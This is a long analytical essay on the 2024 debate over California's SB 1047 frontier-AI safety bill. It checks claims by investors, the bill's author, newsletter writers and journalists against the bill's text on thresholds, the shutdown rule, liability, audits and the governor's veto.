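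The bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was a more serious problem for open developers. Brookings cited evidence that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, a jury might well decide that publishing its weights was careless. Wiener said it was false that SB 1047 would "effectively ban open source releases", but he defended only the shutdown rule and his efforts to include open-source developers in the bill's advisory bodies. He did not discuss the release ban, although Mowshowitz had already conceded in May that the safety requirements might eventually limit how capable open models could be.

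Ramaswamy was also partly right that the July text contained no specific protection for open models. The June rewrite had removed the clearest one, the exclusion for open licences. The remaining protections, such as the limit on responsibility for heavily fine-tuned derivatives, helped open developers but also applied to closed developers.

### Did the bill cover start-ups?

Wiener repeatedly told the investors that the bill didn't apply to start-ups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy disagreed for several reasons, the first being that many AI start-ups, including some funded by a16z, had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted the cost of the computing used to train one model, and a company that has raised $100 million will also spend it on salaries, failed experiments and serving customers. The bill also covered only models trained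 with more than 10^26 operations, and no publicly released model had used that many.

Wiener's wording was also a little too absolute. The bill had no exemption for young companies, so a start-up rich enough to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google. Lovely argued more carefully in *The Nation* that a start-up able to pay for one of the largest training runs in history could probably afford to test the result.

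Ramaswamy's second argument was that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". This was literally correct on 2 August, because the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, did not yet include a minimum cost. Wiener mentioned "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning once in his letter, but left it out when he wrote that only models costing over $100 million were covered.

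Few start-ups could afford the roughly $21 million of fine-tuning then needed to reach the computation threshold, so it worked much like a price threshold. But the Frontier Model Division could have lowered it from 2027. Ramaswamy wrongly claimed that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on that power. The Division had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and it could not change the $100 million minimum for new models, although the bill set no minimum price for fine-tuned models.

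Ramaswamy then made a much broader claim, that anyone who modifies a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". He noted that a copy of a covered model counted as a derivative even if someone had changed it without fine-tuning, for example by connecting it to other tools. But he did not discuss the definition of a developer, which matters because the main duties applied to developers. The Assembly's June text defined a developer as a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning with enough computing power to pass the threshold. A start-up that connected a covered model to its customer database would have made a derivative without becoming a developer, and the company that trained the original would have remained responsible.

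Brookings wrote that a16z had reached its conclusion about fine-tuning "by misconstruing the bill's definition of 'developer'". That criticism is fair for the claim about any modification, but Brookings quoted the sentence about training costs, which was accurate when Ramaswamy wrote it. Legislators added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning two weeks later. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) described the definition in the August text, which included both computing power and cost.

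Ramaswamy's third argument was that the bill would cover more and more companies as AI developed. He wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold (Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) and that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year". But he was using the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to additional training of a model that was already covered. Developers had trained all three models from scratch, using less than the 10^26 operations required for coverage, and no existing model was covered.

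He was right that the number of covered models would grow, since the computation used in leading models was rising about fourfold a year. But most of the new covered models would have come from companies spending more, and the $100 million minimum would have exempted models that crossed the computing threshold only because computing got cheaper. Ramaswamy compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s that would now apply to a smartphone. Those controls were based on a computer's speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. At the speed he gave, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

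The bill could still have affected start-ups indirectly. Ramaswamy warned that a business built on a covered model might suddenly lose access if a court ordered the developer to shut it down. The bill did allow such orders, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat. For most of a16z's companies, losing access was a more realistic worry than becoming developers of covered models themselves.

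### Could the state sue before anyone was hurt?

Wiener also told the investors that liability under the bill was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than what developers already faced. Anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. Under SB 1047, he wrote, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs".

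That last condition was not in the bill. The 5 June text set different conditions for different court orders. To get an injunction or have a model deleted, the state had to show death, bodily harm, damage to property, theft or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", a much lower threshold than a catastrophe. For the large fines tied to the cost of training, the state did not have to show any harm, but the fines were delayed until 2026.

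The Assembly committee's summary of the text it proposed on 18 June made the same distinction. It limited court orders and damages, but not fines, to cases of harm or imminent risk. The clearest confirmation came from one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that developers could "now" face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and described this as a limit on penalties for other violations. The July text must therefore have allowed such penalties.

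Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing to train a covered model and never wrote a safety protocol, but nothing went wrong. Under the bill as it stood before August, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $20 million, or 10 per cent of that spending, for a first violation in 2026, whereas by Wiener's account the state could have done nothing.

Wiener seems to have understood by mid-August that the bill allowed enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked legislators to end what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement", and Lovely reported in *The Nation* that Wiener was reluctant to give it up completely.

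Brookings was therefore right that the state could have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm, and that the August amendments changed this. But it overstated the change when it wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also described the new limit as applying to civil actions in general. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) more precisely said that the limit applied to civil penalties.

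In the California Legislature's final text, the large fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the harm did not have to be critical. Property damage caused by a violation could be enough. The text listed injunctions separately, without this condition, though Calvin explained that ordinary California law would still have required a threat of irreparable injury. The state could therefore have asked a judge to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt, but it could no longer have fined a company just for missing paperwork.

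Ramaswamy was right that the bill created new liability, at least for developers of covered models. It added duties to those in existing law, and the state could enforce them without an injured person bringing a case. He was less convincing when he argued that negligence claims against software companies are already limited because customers sign contracts, quoting a California Supreme Court decision about "pure economic loss". The bill mainly concerned deaths and attacks on infrastructure, and most victims of those would never have signed a contract with the developer.

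### Leaving California and the letters from Congress

Y Combinator's letter argued that companies outside California would be free of the bill's duties, giving developers "a massive incentive" to leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they had their headquarters. Ramaswamy replied that the text did not mention doing business in California. He was right about the wording, since the definitions of a developer and a person did not mention the state.

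A court would probably have applied the release rules to a company that moved to Texas but still sold access to its model in San Francisco. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, as Ramaswamy wrote, but such a sale is conduct inside California. The duties before training were less certain to apply, because all of that work could have taken place elsewhere. Wiener presented the question as settled, but the courts would have had to decide it.

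Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce. This is in some tension with his claim that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state, though lawyers often make alternative arguments that don't have to be consistent with each other.

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised the same worry. In a letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) warned of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. They cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. This was reasonable evidence that a company might withhold a product, but weaker evidence that companies would move, since moving would not have helped them if they still wanted Californian customers. In a separate letter to the Assembly speaker, the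 House Science Committee Democrats argued that openness "promotes competition and innovation" by giving small firms access to markets.

On 11 August, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some of the claims were "factually inaccurate". He also complained that he first learned of her concerns when his staff received her letter.

Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California then wrote to Newsom. According to *Transformer*, they claimed that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from NIST that did not yet exist. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, replied that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance and that NIST had already published some in July.

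Gandhi was right about the August text. The eight members of Congress were describing an older version of the bill, from before the committee removed the requirement in its rewrite of 20 June.

The mistake then spread through citations. Pelosi cited Li and the representatives when she announced her opposition, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the representatives in its letter asking for a veto. Lovely and *Transformer* described this as laundering a16z's claims through people with better reputations. But the citations don't show that Li or the representatives took their arguments from a16z. CalChamber had been making the shutdown argument since the spring, and they could have found it there.

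### The charge of lying

In *The Nation*, Lovely wrote that a16z's founders and partners had "brazenly lied" about the bill. *Transformer* used the words "outright lies". Supporting a charge of lying requires evidence that a statement misrepresented the bill's text and that the speaker knew it did.

Several of the investors' statements were false when they made them:

- Developers had to prove that their models could never cause harm.
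- A developer could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse.
- Anyone who modified a covered model would take on the bill's duties.

The claim about the shutdown rule was arguable while the bill still had its June wording. The complaint that "reasonable assurance" was vague was also arguable, since the bill said only what the phrase did not mean. The claims that start-ups would leave California or that America would lose its lead to China were predictions. The bill's supporters had good reasons to doubt them, but such predictions are lies only if the people making them privately expect something else.

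It is harder to establish whether a16z knew its statements were false. Midha may not have noticed the sentence on certainty, which was two weeks old. But by 2 August Ramaswamy had quoted that sentence in his letter, where he also conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct. If anyone at the firm kept claiming after that date that developers had to prove their models safe, the firm already had the correct text. Lovely found a similar claim in open letters and newspaper articles by people at a16z, but didn't show which of them came after Ramaswamy's letter.

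*Transformer* also cited an older episode as evidence of bad faith. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem of understanding how AI models work inside. Martin Casado later retracted this but left the statement pinned on Twitter. *Transformer* called the retraction "confessing the lie", but people also retract honest mistakes, so the pinned statement is stronger evidence of bad faith than the retraction.

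Supporters made the same kinds of errors. The *Transformer* fact-check stated that SB 1047 "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", but until June a developer claiming an exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Brookings wrote that the bill had originally defined covered models by computing power alone, overlooking the performance test that Ball had criticised in February. Wiener's statement about catastrophes was probably the most serious error, because it concerned when the state could punish a company and appeared in a letter meant to correct other people's inaccuracies.

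Each side also questioned the other's motives. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things". Hashim had worked in that movement. *Transformer* said the critics had put "personal profits" ahead of the truth.

*Transformer* exempted two critics from the charge of lying, saying that Ball and the technology journalist Timothy Lee had criticised the bill in good faith. Ball had written in the spring that developers would have to "guarantee" under penalty of perjury that their models were safe, which is close to what Midha said in June. *Transformer* evidently did not consider someone a liar just for misdescribing the standard. Ball had argued his case in detail and publicly withdrawn a claim when Mowshowitz challenged it, while Midha spoke for a firm with a campaign website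 and nearly 100 investments in AI companies.

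## August 2024: the final guide and its case for the amended bill

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee made the last large set of amendments to SB 1047 in mid-August 2024. Mowshowitz then published *Guide to SB 1047*, his fullest defence of the bill. This time, the text he described was unlikely to change much before the vote. He concluded that the bill was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

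The guide begins with two short summaries for people who will never read a bill, followed by a list of what they leave out. Mowshowitz then goes through the text clause by clause, quoting the important parts so that readers can check him. The last part labels and answers thirty complaints. He calls nine false claims and fifteen objections, meaning arguments that deserve an answer. Three more, including the warning that the Frontier Model Division would overregulate, are at least partly moot because an amendment removed what they objected to. He doesn't count the remaining three as objections, including the complaint that the bill's supporters had bad motives.

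Some of the labels are too harsh. One "false claim" was that several companies could split up an expensive fine-tune so that none of them reached the threshold. Mowshowitz himself called this "a reasonable worry to raise" and predicted that a court would see through the trick. He was probably right, but the August amendments had just specified that a single developer had to reach the threshold, so the worry had a basis in the bill's text. Another "false claim", that start-ups would leave California, was a prediction, and his offer to bet against it was a better response than calling it false.

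### What a developer spending over $100 million had to do

A company that planned to train a covered model would have had duties at three stages:

- **Before training**, it had to secure the model, be able to shut down the copies it controlled and publish its safety and security protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The protocol had to set out the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.
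- **Before release**, it had to run the tests, record the results and put reasonable safeguards in place. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to it.
- **After release**, it had to tell the Attorney General about the new model within 30 days and about any safety incident within 72 hours. Every year it had to review its protocol and sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor.

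Employees could report violations or serious risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. Operators of large computing clusters had to find out who their biggest customers were and whether those customers planned to train a covered model.

Mowshowitz argued for the bill mainly on grounds of transparency. He thought its most important addition to existing law was letting outsiders see and criticise the leading developers' plans. In his short version, he wrote that developers had to publish their safety test results, but in his own reading of the clause he mentioned only a duty to record them in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The bill did require developers to publish the protocol and the auditor's report, with redactions, so the public would have learned which tests a company planned and whether an auditor thought it had complied, but not necessarily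 how the model had scored. The same mistake about publishing results appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, a late August podcast episode whose host, Nathan Labenz, recommended Mowshowitz's write-ups.

The short version also made fines sound rarer than they would have been. In it, Mowshowitz wrote that a violation had to cause or materially enable critical harm, but the clause he quoted further down also covers lesser harms, including theft. Read literally, that clause would have let the state fine a developer whose careless security allowed somebody to steal a model, even if the thief never used it.

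### The floors that no agency could lower

The guide's first and most repeated point is that no agency could lower the bill's dollar thresholds. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change the computation threshold, but the dollar amounts would rise with inflation, and only the legislature could otherwise change them, by passing another law. If the agency had cut the computation threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, a model that cost $30 million might have met it, but would still have fallen below the cost threshold.

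Mowshowitz went slightly further and wrote that lowering the computation thresholds "would not do anything". This was right for new models, because 10^26 operations already cost less than $100 million. For fine-tuning, it depended on the price of computing. Reaching the computation threshold in 2024 cost about twice the $10 million floor, so the agency could have lowered the threshold to cover companies that spent between the two amounts. Mowshowitz expected computing prices to fall enough by 2027 to close that gap.

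He believed that few people understood the dollar floors. Someone had told him that only about 25 per cent of people in their informal survey were confident that the $100 million threshold could not come down. The guide doesn't say who ran the survey, how many people answered or what the question was, so the number is hearsay. It also doesn't separate people who had misread the bill from those who had never read it or who expected the legislature to change the law later. The confusion was understandable, because fine-tuning had no dollar floor until August.

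Ball pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that with a $10 million floor, Meta would have been responsible for the vast majority of fine-tunes of a covered Llama model. Labenz, who said he would sign the bill if he were governor, thought the floor was too high for much the same reason. It seemed to him potentially unfair to Meta and too lenient on companies that build applications.

### If negligence is already unlawful

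Some critics said SB 1047 was unnecessary because the law already punished negligence. Mowshowitz agreed that victims could already sue a developer whose carelessness caused them great harm, but argued that a bill forbidding only what the law already forbade could hardly destroy an industry. "Either what you wanted to do was already illegal, or it remains legal," he wrote. In his view, a company that saw the bill as a ban on its business was admitting that the business depended on negligence it had expected to get away with.

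The argument doesn't apply to opponents who thought only the user of a model should be liable. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, recalled on the podcast that a16z had called the bill unnecessary because laws against terrorism and cyberattacks already existed. Those laws punish the attacker, so a16z could accept them and oppose any new duty on the developer without contradiction.

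For everyone else, the dilemma depended on whether negligence law covered AI developers. Legal scholars mostly thought it did. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) explained that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. In one of its examples, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The paper considered the company plausibly liable, but warned that courts might disagree about whether the misuse was foreseeable, and that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from similar claims.

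Ball was more doubtful. He said cyberattacks cause billions of dollars in damage every year, and the companies whose software makes them possible hardly ever pay for it. Without SB 1047, he argued, courts might have come to treat AI the same way, whereas the bill made liability "a certainty". Calvin agreed that few negligence cases against software companies had succeeded, partly because causation is hard to prove. But he expected courts to find somebody responsible after a real catastrophe, and cited the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma as a precedent.

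"A certainty" is too strong, since the state would still have had to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm. But Ball correctly pointed out that the dilemma left out the many plans that were neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and that no court had ever considered. A company could reasonably expect to lose more lawsuits with the bill than without it.

Later developments somewhat support Mowshowitz's premise. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. He also notes that a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. However, that suit concerned a chatbot's effect on its own user, which is quite different from a stranger using a model to attack a power grid.

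"Already illegal" also obscures a difference in when the law applies. Tort law offers no compensation for carelessness that injures nobody, but the amended bill would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whether or not harm followed, and would have let the Attorney General ask a judge to stop the release. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, describe this as a kind of statutory negligence that the government could enforce without a specific harm.

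### Costs for a company that was already careful

Mowshowitz himself listed several ways the bill would change a lawsuit, and some of them would have affected careful companies too. This counts against the other half of the dilemma, which holds that a careful company would have had nothing to fear.

The Attorney General's power to seek fines was probably the least of these. For the smallest covered model, the largest first fine was only 2 per cent of the minimum damage that counted as critical harm. Ball worried more about the first case. He imagined an ambitious prosecutor suing after a cyberattack, with little evidence of what the attacker had asked the model to do, and a single judge setting the national standard for what "materially enabled" meant. Calvin answered that judges have always made negligence law one case at a time. A private lawsuit could produce the same bad ruling, and a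 Californian decision would not bind courts elsewhere. But the Attorney General would not have needed to wait for a victim to sue, so the first case might well have come sooner.

The documents SB 1047 required could have helped or hurt a developer in court. The guide cites Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, as saying that tort law is meant to deter negligence, so a statute that reminds people what negligence is can be useful even if the rules stay the same. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan describes how the fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. A company's safety records may show that it was careful, but they also help a plaintiff's lawyers prove that it knew about a danger, which can lead to punitive damages. SB 1047 would have made it harder for companies to avoid looking, because it made tests and records compulsory, although developers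 would still have chosen the tests. A careful company that found and recorded a real risk might have been worse off in court because of the bill.

Small procedural failures could also have mattered. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute aimed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

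Mowshowitz accepted that the yearly audits were a real expense. His evidence on their price was his own prediction market, which he described as very lightly traded. It gave an 81 per cent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000, and he inferred that audits were unlikely to cost more than 1 per cent of a model's training computation. At $500,000 a year, two audits of the smallest covered model would cost 1 per cent and a third would exceed it, not counting the company's own staff time. That is still a small cost for a developer of this size.

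Ball worried instead about the binding rules that the Government Operations Agency would have written for auditors. He suggested that the agency might tell auditors to examine how customers used a model. The developer of an open model has no records of this and could never pass such an audit. Ball said he hadn't thought this through in detail, and the bill didn't call for such a rule. But writing the rules for auditors was one of the few ways an agency could have made the law stricter without going back to the legislature.

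Nobody could estimate the cost of requiring developers to take "reasonable care". Mowshowitz wrote that reasonable care ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means", but he thought the alternatives were worse. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for any harm however careful it had been, and under a government checklist, officials would choose the tests. The bill gave courts some guidance, requiring them to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

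After the veto, Ball told Rozenshtein and colleagues that publishing safety plans was a good idea and would have helped clarify the standard of reasonable care. He still thought it was very hard to know what reasonable care meant for a technology that changed so quickly. He also couldn't see how the bill was compatible with open versions of the much more capable models he expected in three or four years. Wiener, by contrast, had insisted to Frazier that the language was not ambiguous.

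Ball was closer to the truth. The guide explains reasonable care using the example of a driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with the headlights off. Jurors can judge that case because they know how careful drivers behave, but only a handful of companies were building frontier models in 2024, and their safety practices were new. Mowshowitz's dilemma is a good answer to people who called the bill a ban on AI development, but it doesn't show that the bill would have placed no burden on careful developers.

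### Good reasons to oppose the bill, and to want a stronger one

At the end of the guide, Mowshowitz named three good reasons to oppose SB 1047. A person might not believe that AI could cause catastrophes, might reject regulation on principle, or might think companies should go ahead even when they were negligently enabling a catastrophe. He added that someone could put the costs higher and the benefits lower than he did, though he thought most high cost estimates came from misreading the bill.

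Ball's position didn't fit any of the three main reasons. On The Cognitive Revolution he called the bill "very much improved" and said a simplified federal version could basically be enough for the next few years. But he doubted that California should be the one to act. The Government Operations Agency mainly provides internal services such as personnel and IT, and he didn't expect Texas to accept rules made in Sacramento. He also wanted more evidence that AI would soon become dramatically more powerful before changing how the law has traditionally treated software. Mowshowitz had answered the arguments about timing and federal law earlier in the guide, but he left them off his final list. Very few opponents would recognise the third reason on that list as their own.

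Steve Newman, another guest, was starting a project to make public arguments about AI more constructive. He was less willing than Ball to wait. Ball expected Congress to act once models did something frightening, citing the government's quick response to Covid. Newman had noticed how little governments did afterwards to prepare for the next pandemic. He said that AI policy offered only "degrees of bad answers", including doing nothing, but that this didn't justify passing just any bill.

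In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and he recommended building on tort law instead. In his 2026 article he quotes that passage, says that such capabilities are now emerging and calls for rules that apply before harm occurs.

Mowshowitz also took seriously the opposite complaint, that the amendments had weakened the bill too much. He conceded that reasonable care was a low standard if the whole industry was careless, and that without the Frontier Model Division it was unclear who in government would develop the necessary expertise. He also acknowledged that a model might be permanently on the internet before the state could impose a fine. He would have preferred a stronger bill, but he thought the amendments had reduced its drawbacks more than its benefits.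 LawAI, a legal research group, called for much stronger measures in a commentary on an earlier version, arguing that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe even if the Attorney General could not prove that their safety plan was inadequate.

Fines and damages after the event are also least effective against the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $5 billion has no more to lose from a $200 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. SB 1047 was written for such disasters, and the August amendments left it more dependent on penalties that would usually come too late. The Attorney General could still sue to stop a dangerous release, but Mowshowitz considered that "a high bar to clear".

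### AB 3211, a bill that both sides disliked

Mowshowitz supported SB 1047 but criticized AB 3211, another California bill of 2024. AB 3211 was a response to deepfakes and dealt with watermarks, which identify content as AI-generated. According to Mowshowitz, it required watermarking to be 99 per cent reliable, even retroactively, and gave companies 24 hours to report problems much less urgent than the incidents for which SB 1047 allowed 72. After Ball warned about the bill, Mowshowitz published a post confirming the warning, and he wrote in the guide that AB 3211 would do far more harm than SB 1047.

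So he was willing to oppose an AI bill and to agree publicly with the man he had been arguing with since February. This is weaker evidence that he read SB 1047 fairly, because AB 3211 had little to do with catastrophic risk, the issue he cared about most. Ball, on the other side, showed some of the same independence. He said on the podcast that several California AI bills were worse than SB 1047, such as AB 2930, which he thought would make even an electrician write an impact assessment before using AI to draft bids.

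### The veto and Alexander's account of the campaign

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Ball had correctly predicted on the podcast that the legislature would pass the bill and that Newsom would veto it.

Scott Alexander then told the supporters' version of events in "Our Side of the Story", a post on Astral Codex Ten. He acknowledged relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. He reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together. He didn't believe Newsom's complaint that the bill overlooked smaller models, because opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that it wouldn't apply to them. He suspected that Newsom owed favours to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 campaign to recall the governor. Alexander offered no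 evidence of a bargain, and he admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

His most interesting evidence came from the stock market. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, and when trading resumed, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. A prediction market had given the bill a 33 per cent chance the day before, so the veto should have raised prices by about a third of whatever damage investors expected. This is decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry, but it doesn't rule out a modest cost. If investors had expected the bill to reduce these companies' value by 1 per cent, the veto would have added a third of a per cent, which ordinary daily movements would hide. The comparison also left out Meta, which had the most to lose if the bill discouraged open models.

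Alexander disagreed with Ball about what supporters should do next. Ball urged them not to ally with unions and other groups that disliked AI in general. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Alexander replied that supporters had already weakened the bill and the large technology companies had ignored every concession. He thought it was up to Ball to show that any opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill.

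## What reporters took from the two sides

Newsletter writers had argued over SB 1047 for months before most newspapers covered it. When Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed the veto on the podcast of the legal site *Lawfare* in October 2024, Ball recalled that much of the debate had taken place on Twitter and Substack, and that "conventional media came in much later". Reporters who arrived in the summer could therefore draw on detailed readings of the bill from both sides. It is harder to show that they did, because reporters rarely say where they learned what a clause means.

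Comparing what reporters wrote with the bill gives some indication of what they took from the two sides. The ten items compared here are only a selection. Two come from *Fortune*, and Lovely wrote or co-wrote three, so they show which mistakes reached the public but not how common those mistakes were.

### Thresholds, the shutdown rule and jail

From June 2024, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a *Fortune* article of 15 July, Goldman (2024) correctly gave both conditions, though not the separate rule for fine-tuning. On 12 August, The Markup wrongly reported that a system was covered if it cost more than $100 million "or" passed the computing threshold. That rule would have covered a small company that passed 10^26 operations for $20 million once computing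 became cheaper. The actual bill would not have, and this was the main point in dispute between Wiener and the start-up investors. Local News Matters (2024) republished the story two days later. CalMatters, which shared the story, tells outlets that reuse its work not to edit it, so they repeat mistakes like this one.

Other reporters gave only the cost threshold, including Brice (2024) in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (*Fortune*, 26 August) and Lovely in *The American Prospect* two days later. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly's vote with both dollar figures, $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, and attributed them to Wiener. Leaving out the computing threshold did little harm, because at 2024 prices nearly any training run that cost $100 million would have passed that threshold too.

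Brice made a larger mistake about fines, putting them at up to $50,000 for a first violation. A developer's first fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, which came to more than $10 million for a newly trained covered model.

Reporters covered the shutdown rule worst. In mid-August, *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, in Casey Newton's technology newsletter Platformer, said that large models needed a "kill switch" so that developers could stop them. Brice described a way to "pull the plug". Neither mentioned that the duty was limited to copies the developer controlled. The clause was still badly worded the week Newton wrote, which partly excuses him, but by 26 August the text stated the limit plainly. Both accounts were accurate but incomplete, and a reader who had also heard that the kill switch would destroy open-source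 AI would have found nothing in either article to cast doubt on that claim. Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an explainer that September, did mention that key requirements applied only to models "controlled by the developer".

Reporters did better on whether developers could go to jail. The Markup explained that developers would commit perjury if they lied about a model's design or testing, which is close to the legal rule. Platformer and Brice reported that the August amendments had removed the criminal penalty. Goldman mentioned certification "under penalty of perjury" and quoted the head of a start-up who objected to it, but didn't explain that an honest mistake is not perjury. Wiener had explained this in the 1 July letter that Goldman quoted elsewhere in the article.

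Goldman also repeated that letter's mistaken claim that the Attorney General could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs", although the Assembly committee's analysis had contradicted it a month earlier. Six weeks later Brice reported Anthropic's complaint that an earlier version of the bill let the state sue "even if no safety disaster occurred". Anthropic's description was correct, so *Fortune* had given its readers two incompatible accounts of the same bill.

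Goldman was equally trusting of critics. The start-up executive said that officials "could move the threshold up or down", and the article didn't mention that this was true only of the computing threshold. Quoting one mistake from each side made the article look balanced but left readers worse informed than if the reporter had read the bill.

The fact-check that Lovely wrote with *Transformer* accused a16z of hiding that liability "only applied to" people who intentionally lied to the government. That was true of criminal liability, but the a16z sentence it quoted also covered civil liability, and a developer could be sued for carelessness.

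| Report | Thresholds | Shutdown rule | Criminal liability | Newsletter writer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, *Fortune*, 15 July 2024 | Right for new models | Not mentioned | Perjury mentioned, not explained | None |
| heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, August 2024 | Only "a certain size" | Repeats Li's warning | Not mentioned | None |
| The Markup, 12 August 2024 | Wrong: "or" instead of "and" | Not mentioned | Right | None |
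| Lovely, *The Nation*, 15 August 2024 | Right for new models | Gives Wiener's account | Rejects the jail claim without explaining perjury | None |
| Platformer, mid-August 2024 | Right | No mention of developer control | Right | None |
| Brice, *Fortune*, 26 August 2024 | Cost only | No mention of developer control | Right | None |
| The American Prospect, 28 August 2024 | Cost only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None from either side |
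| Lovely with *Transformer*, late summer 2024 | Cost only | Treats Wiener's reading as settled | Right, but blurs civil liability | Ball and Lee |
| Rozenshtein and colleagues, podcast, 4 October 2024 | Wrong: "or" instead of "and" | Roughly right, after a correction | Not mentioned | Mowshowitz and Ball |
| Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, September 2025 | Only "large developers" | SB 53 had no such rule | Calls the 2024 jail claim misleading | Ball |

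The three pieces of coverage that name Ball or Mowshowitz are a specialist podcast and two articles from *Transformer*, itself a newsletter. The five ordinary news reports, by Goldman, heise online, The Markup, Platformer and Brice, don't name any newsletter writer from either side.

### Journalists who said what had persuaded them

The clearest case of direct citation concerns the veto of SB 1047. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and senior editor at *Lawfare*, told listeners that Newsom's veto message was "extremely puzzling". He recommended Mowshowitz's line-by-line commentary on it as "pretty helpful", while adding that he perhaps didn't share Mowshowitz's views on AI safety. That June, Rozenshtein had written an article with Ball arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. A supporter's guide therefore did reach someone on the other side, but only after the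 veto, and on the subject of Newsom's reasoning, which Ball also found contradictory.

Nathan Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that the August amendments had persuaded him to support the bill again. During the summer he had been inclined to withdraw his tentative support, because he thought the bill gave a state board too much power and that a misguided board could do more harm than good. He borrowed Mowshowitz's description of the amended version as a transparency bill. He was partly mistaken about the amendments, since he said the board was "entirely removed" when legislators had kept it.

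Newton was just as open about his view, which came from politicians. He wrote in Platformer that he was "sympathetic to the members of Congress" who found SB 1047 premature. He thought existing models had shown no risk of catastrophe, expected President Biden's executive order to give some protection, and preferred one national rule to fifty state experiments. These arguments are about timing and federal power, so reading the bill's text could not have settled them.

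But he also quoted the representatives' complaint that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". A few paragraphs earlier he had reported that developers no longer had to certify their testing under penalty of perjury and only had to take reasonable care. The representatives had written before those changes passed, so they were complaining about a stricter bill than the one he had just described.

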